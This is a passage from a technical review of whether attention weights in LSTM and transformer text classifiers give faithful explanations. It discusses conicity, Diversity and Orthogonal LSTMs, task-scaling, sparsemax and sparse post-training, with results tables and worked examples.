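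*Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) tests three ways to improve the weights directly: encouraging sparse attention, training the weights to match a heuristic, and training them to match the words that human annotators marked. All three make the heat maps more plausible to some degree, but the paper concludes that the layer that adds context plays a crucial role regardless of the method. This agrees with Tutek and Šnajder's focus on the hidden states, although it concerns only plausibility.

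Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) take a more favourable view of ordinary attention in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*. They estimated the mutual information between hidden states and the model's output, whereas Tutek and Šnajder had used the input. They ranked each text's hidden states by attention weight, then pooled states of the same rank across the dataset. With a bidirectional LSTM and additive attention, the ranks with higher weights consistently tended to contain more information about the output. The order became unreliable only where the weights were nearly equal.

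Both findings can be true of the same model. If the hidden state at "was" carries information from "waste", a high weight there correctly marks that state as informative. Wen and colleagues show that unregularised attention can be good at finding such states. But someone reading the shaded text still needs to know which words the information came from.

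## Keeping hidden states different from one another

Mohankumar and colleagues compare the hidden states of a text with each other, whereas tying compares each hidden state with the word at its own position. They argue that attention weights mean little in an ordinary LSTM because its hidden states all point in similar directions, forming a narrow cone. Any weighted average of these states also lies in the cone, so the decoder receives nearly the same vector whatever the weights are, and makes nearly the same prediction.

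### Measuring the cone

Conicity is the average cosine similarity between the hidden states and their mean:

$$\mathrm{conicity}(H) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \cos(h_t, \mu), \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} h_j$$

The hidden states (4, 3) and (3, 4) have the mean (3.5, 3.5). Each has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with that mean, so their conicity is 0.99. The conicity of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is still 0.71, even though they are perpendicular, because each vector makes up half of the mean. This effect is smaller in longer texts. The conicity of $T$ mutually perpendicular vectors of equal length is $1/\sqrt{T}$, which is 0.23 for 19 words and 0.07 for 179.

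Vectors with random directions in a space of 256 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. This explains the low conicities that Mohankumar and colleagues give for random directions, such as 0.25 on SST, 0.08 on IMDB and 0.02 on Diabetes. Across all their tasks, conicity ranges from 0.02 to 0.30 for random directions and from 0.43 to 0.77 for the base model's hidden states.

The hidden states are clearly far more aligned than random vectors, but calling their cone "narrow" is an overstatement. Their average cosine with the mean vector on IMDB is 0.69, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. A unit vector at that angle has a slightly larger component perpendicular to the mean than along it, so the per-token logits can still differ considerably.

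### Two ways to spread the states

The Orthogonal LSTM changes the last step of the LSTM update. The gates and the cell work as before and produce a provisional state $\hat h_t$. The network then adds up all the earlier hidden states and removes the part of $\hat h_t$ that points in the direction of their sum:

$$
\hat h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t), \qquad g_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} h_i, \qquad h_t = \hat h_t - \frac{\hat h_t^\top g_t}{g_t^\top g_t}\, g_t
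$$

Suppose the first hidden state is (1, 0) and the next provisional state is (0.8, 0.6). The network removes the part along (1, 0), which is (0.8, 0), and keeps (0, 0.6). If the third provisional state is again (0.8, 0.6), the network removes the part along the sum of the earlier states, (1, 0.6), which leaves only about (−0.05, 0.09). A state that mostly repeats earlier ones shrinks almost to nothing. But the cell $c_t$ keeps the old content, so the network can still use it at later positions.

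The Diversity LSTM keeps the ordinary update and adds conicity to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln p(y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{conicity}(H)$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability of the correct label. (The formula in the paper lacks the logarithm, but the accompanying description requires it.) On the classification datasets $\lambda$ is 0.5, which makes the penalty strong. Lowering conicity from 0.69 to 0.08 reduces the loss by about 0.3, as much as raising the probability of the correct label from 0.74 to 1.

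### Results on the classification datasets

The next table gives the percentage accuracy of four networks, then the conicity of the three that are LSTMs. The network without context processes each word separately and has an attention layer on top. The tweets dataset is about adverse drug reactions.

| Dataset | No context | Base | Diversity | Orthogonal | Conicity: base, Diversity, Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
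| SST | 80.05 | 81.79 | 79.95 | 80.05 | 0.68, 0.20, 0.28 |
| IMDB | 88.29 | 89.49 | 88.54 | 88.71 | 0.69, 0.08, 0.18 |
| Yelp | 92.85 | 95.60 | 95.40 | 96.00 | 0.53, 0.06, 0.18 |
| Amazon | 87.88 | 93.73 | 92.90 | 93.04 | 0.50, 0.05, 0.16 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 87.68 | 93.55 | 91.03 | 92.15 | 0.77, 0.15, 0.23 |
| Diabetes | 85.39 | 92.31 | 91.99 | 87.05 | 0.61, 0.08, 0.12 |
| Anemia | 88.27 | 88.54 | 90.09 | 90.17 | 0.46, 0.09, 0.12 |
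| Tweets | 80.60 | 87.02 | 87.04 | 83.20 | 0.77, 0.24, 0.27 |

Diversity training lowers conicity to roughly the level of random directions or below on most datasets. It reduces accuracy by at most about 2.5 points. The Orthogonal LSTM's hard constraint is riskier, since accuracy drops by more than five points on Diabetes.

Mohankumar and colleagues then erased hidden states in order of attention until the decision changed, as Serrano and Smith had done. In several datasets, the base model's decision changed only after a large fraction of the states had been erased, while the decisions of both modified networks changed much sooner. Shuffling the attention weights also changed the modified networks' predictions significantly more than the base model's. These results are encouraging, but both tests act only on the attention layer and cannot show which words the hidden states represent.

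In another test, Mohankumar and colleagues trained a separate network for each model to extract a rationale, a short selection of words from which the classifier can still predict the label. Accuracy on the rationales alone stayed within 5% of accuracy on the full texts. The researchers then measured the share of attention that fell on the rationale words. On IMDB, this share rose from 47.2% in the base model to 76.1% in the Diversity LSTM, even though the rationales were shorter. Across the eight datasets, the Diversity LSTM gave rationales 53.5% more attention on average.

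That average somewhat overstates the typical increase because it includes a 169% increase on the tweets. Without them, the average is 37%. On Amazon, the share of attention on rationales rose only from 34.6% to 39.6%, while the rationales grew from 16% to 24% of the text, so the typical rationale word received less attention than before. SST and IMDB are much clearer evidence, since attention on rationales rose there while the rationales shrank.

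Diversity training also makes the heat maps look more sensible. In the base model, punctuation marks received 28.6% of the attention on Yelp, though they make up only 11.0% of the tokens. The training reduced this to 3.1%. On Amazon the share fell from 34.0% to 13.8%, and across the four sentiment datasets attention to adjectives rose by 49% on average. The base model's high weights on punctuation may correctly mark informative states, because these LSTMs process text from left to right and the hidden state at a full stop can summarise the whole sentence before it. But such a weight is useless to a reader who sees only a shaded full stop.

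Mohankumar and colleagues asked 15 in-house annotators, all computer science graduates, to compare the two models' heat maps on 200 test examples sampled from each of four datasets. The annotators saw the text, both heat maps and both predictions. They chose which heat map explained the prediction better overall, which highlighted all the necessary words, and which highlighted only important words. Three people judged each example and the majority decided, though annotators could skip unclear cases. On Yelp, the only one of the four datasets with a single text to classify, they preferred the Diversity LSTM in 72.3% of the overall comparisons. Their preference for it was strongest on highlighting only important words (89.5%) and weakest on highlighting all the necessary words (64.9%), which fits the drop in attention on punctuation. The study measures plausibility, since the annotators could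 not know which words either model had used.

### The direction that matters

Conicity treats all directions in the space of hidden states alike. But the decoder multiplies every hidden state by the same vector $w$, so a difference between two states changes the prediction only if it has a component along $w$. The next table gives two invented pairs of hidden states for "dreadful" and "film", with $w = (20, 0)$ and $b = 0$.

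| "dreadful" | "film" | Conicity | Per-token logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.2, 0.9) | (0, 0.9) | 0.99 | −4 and 0 |
| (−0.15, 0.75) | (−0.15, −0.75) | 0.20 | −3 and −3 |

The states in the top row lie in a very narrow cone, yet moving all the attention from "dreadful" to "film" raises the probability of a positive review from 0.02 to 0.5. The large component they share has no effect on the decoder's output. In the bottom row, conicity is as low as in the Diversity LSTM on SST, but every set of weights gives exactly the same prediction. High conicity is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for interchangeable weights. Conicity also ignores the length of the states because it is based on cosine similarity. Two states that point in the same direction have a conicity of 1 even if one is forty times as long as the other and dominates any average that includes it.

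The measurements weakly support this. On question answering, erasing states in order of attention changed the base model's decisions quickly, because the attention fell on the answer words. This happened even on the artificial dataset bAbI 1, which has a conicity of 0.56, higher than Yelp or Amazon.

Conicity can still be a useful penalty. A network could satisfy it by spreading its states only in directions that the decoder ignores, but the shuffling results suggest that this mostly does not happen. Testing the explanation would require comparing conicity with the spread of the per-token logits in the same models. If the logits predicted the effect of shuffling and conicity did not improve the prediction, conicity would be correlated with that effect but would not cause it.

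### Different states, but of which words?

Low conicity also doesn't ensure that a hidden state represents its own word. In the network whose hidden states each encode the previous word, the states are about as varied as the words, so a diversity penalty would be small. The heat map would still shade "little" instead of "dreadful". Tying would penalise this network heavily. The extra attention on rationales suggests that diversity training usually strengthens the link between hidden states and their words, probably because the input words are the easiest source of variety, but the loss doesn't guarantee this.

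The link would also become stronger if the network used less context. On SST the Diversity LSTM scored 79.95, against 80.05 for the network without context, and on IMDB it scored 88.54 against 88.29. Jain and Wallace had already found that attention behaves better without recurrence, so part of the gain on these two datasets may come from the LSTM using less context. Similar accuracy is weak evidence for this, since two models can reach the same score in different ways. For the network without context, Mohankumar and colleagues report only accuracy. Including it in the shuffling and erasure tests would have provided a valuable comparison.

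The results on Yelp and Amazon are evidence against this as a general account. On Amazon, context adds 5.9 points to the base model's accuracy, and the Diversity LSTM keeps 5.0 of them. On Yelp, it keeps 2.6 of the 2.8 points that context adds. Those models evidently still combine information from several words, yet their attention on punctuation fell.

Jukić and colleagues tried the conicity penalty on the bidirectional LSTM in their study of whether explanation methods agree. On SST, the average correlation between the methods rose from 0.65 to 0.90, slightly more than with tying. On IMDB, it fell from 0.72 to 0.64, whereas tying raised it. In the small transformer DistilBERT, the penalty barely changed the correlation on SST, from 0.28 to 0.27, while tying raised it to 0.60. The penalty thus seems to carry over to transformers less well than tying does.

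### Scaling each word's contribution

Other researchers have left the hidden states alone and changed how the attention layer uses them. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, multiply each weighted hidden state by a number $\kappa_t$ that depends only on the word at that position:

$$s = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t\,\kappa_t\,h_t$$

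In the simplest version, the model learns one number for every word in the vocabulary, multiplies the word's embedding by it, and adds up the entries to get $\kappa_t$. A second version learns a separate number for each entry of the embedding, and a third passes the scaled embedding through convolutional filters before adding it up. The factor for "good" is the same after "not" as after "very", so it adds information to the sum that doesn't depend on context.

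Chrysostomou and Aletras tested this with five encoders on five datasets, using both additive and dot-product attention. They removed words from the text itself, in order of importance, and measured what fraction they had to remove before the decision changed (lower is better). The table gives averages for the simplest version, first without scaling and then with it.

| Encoder | Ranked by attention | Ranked by attention × gradient |
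|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.56 → 0.48 | 0.44 → 0.20 |
| GRU | 0.57 → 0.45 | 0.43 → 0.16 |
| Convolutional | 0.45 → 0.47 | 0.27 → 0.16 |
| No context | 0.41 → 0.43 | 0.17 → 0.15 |
| BERT | 0.59 → 0.46 | 0.52 → 0.29 |

The gains are large when words are ranked by their attention weight multiplied by the gradient of the prediction with respect to that weight. When words are ranked by attention alone, the gains are modest, and scaling made the LSTM worse on the test that removes only the top word. Removing that word changed the decision for 4.8% of texts with scaling, compared with 6.2% without it.

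The decomposition of the logit suggests why. With scaling, a position contributes $\alpha_t\kappa_t\,w^\top h_t$, so a heat map of $\alpha_t$ omits two factors instead of one. A word with a weight of 0.85 and a $\kappa_t$ of 0.01 would be shaded darkly but contribute almost nothing. The gradient with respect to $\alpha_t$ includes both missing factors. Scaling therefore improves an attention score that uses this gradient much more than it improves the heat map users normally see. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks in its subtitle why anyone should use attention when gradient-based methods exist, and a remedy that needs the gradient makes that question harder to answer.

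The BERT results come from an attention layer placed on top of BERT, so they provide little evidence about attention inside a transformer. The convolutional version failed in this setup, where the fraction for attention times gradient rose from 0.52 to 0.57.

*Enjoy the Salience* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) trains transformers with a penalty that pulls the last layer's attention weights towards scores from TextRank, a method that finds keywords from how words occur near each other. In 19 of 20 comparisons, significantly fewer words had to be removed to change the model's decision. When words were ranked by attention alone on SST, the fraction that had to be removed fell from 0.55 to 0.42, and F1 stayed at 0.91. The exception was attention on AG News, where the fraction rose from 0.43 to 0.53. TextRank scores don't depend on the task or the model, so the penalty works only to the extent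 that the model comes to rely on the words TextRank scores highly.

### Sparse weights

Sparse attention, which can set weights to exactly zero, aims instead at heat maps that are easier to read. The best-known function for it, sparsemax, replaces the softmax and picks the set of weights closest to the raw scores:

$$\alpha = \arg\min_{p}\ \lVert p - u \rVert_2^2 \qquad \text{subject to } \ p_t \ge 0,\ \ \sum_t p_t = 1$$

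Scores of 2, 1 and 0, which a softmax turns into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, become 1, 0 and 0.

Meister and colleagues compared the attention weights with two sets of gradient-based scores, one for the importance of the hidden states and one for that of the input words. The table shows the average rank correlations, first for softmax and then for sparsemax.

| Dataset | LSTM, hidden states | LSTM, words | Transformer, words |
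|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.77 → 0.98 | 0.36 → 0.31 | 0.67 → 0.44 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.78 → 0.98 | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.54 → 0.47 |
| SST | 0.80 → 0.97 | 0.25 → 0.45 | 0.72 → 0.67 |

The near-perfect correlations for hidden states follow largely from the arithmetic, since a state with zero weight adds nothing to the sum and so has no importance. For words, the correlation fell or hardly changed, except in the LSTM on SST, where it rose. Even there, it did not rise when importance was measured by deleting words (0.35 before and 0.34 after).

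Meister and colleagues suspect that sparsity encourages a network to move information between positions. This is plausible, because if only five positions have any weight, all the evidence must reach the decoder through those five hidden states. Even where sparse attention makes the weights unique by putting all the weight on one position, the hidden state there may summarise the whole text, so the unique weights may not be linked to particular words.

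A milder approach keeps the softmax and penalises evenly spread weights. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* reports that this is hard to get right. With a strong penalty, F1 on a dataset of sentence pairs fell from 0.815 to about 0.793, and in one example pair only one word was highlighted in each sentence, "with" in one and "rug" in the other. Adding LSTM layers made plausible heat maps harder to obtain whatever the penalty.

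### Sparse attention in language models

Work on sparse attention has continued in transformers, with a different aim. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) starts from a trained language model and adds a gate to every connection between two positions. A closed gate sets the connection to exactly zero. Further training minimises the expected number of open gates while holding the model's prediction loss at a chosen target. In GPT-2, only 0.22% of connections stayed active, and the loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, 0.44% stayed active, and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

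Draye and colleagues tested the result by switching components off. When the task was to copy a letter sequence, they needed 61 of the original GPT-2's attention heads (its separate attention components) to account for 90% of the model's preference for the correct answer, but only 9 in the sparse version. Across their tasks, the sparse models needed 5 to 97 times fewer connections. This is stronger evidence than a simple-looking heat map because it shows that the remaining connections produce the model's answers.

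Keeping hidden states different from one another does not restore the link between a position and its word. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) reports that by the middle layers of a transformer, a token's hidden state has lost much of its similarity to the token's original embedding. Attention maps still looked linguistically structured even after the token embeddings were shuffled. Draye and colleagues' sparse models make it easier to trace which positions exchange information, but this does not show what each position contains, and the researchers warn against treating the sparse circuits as complete explanations.
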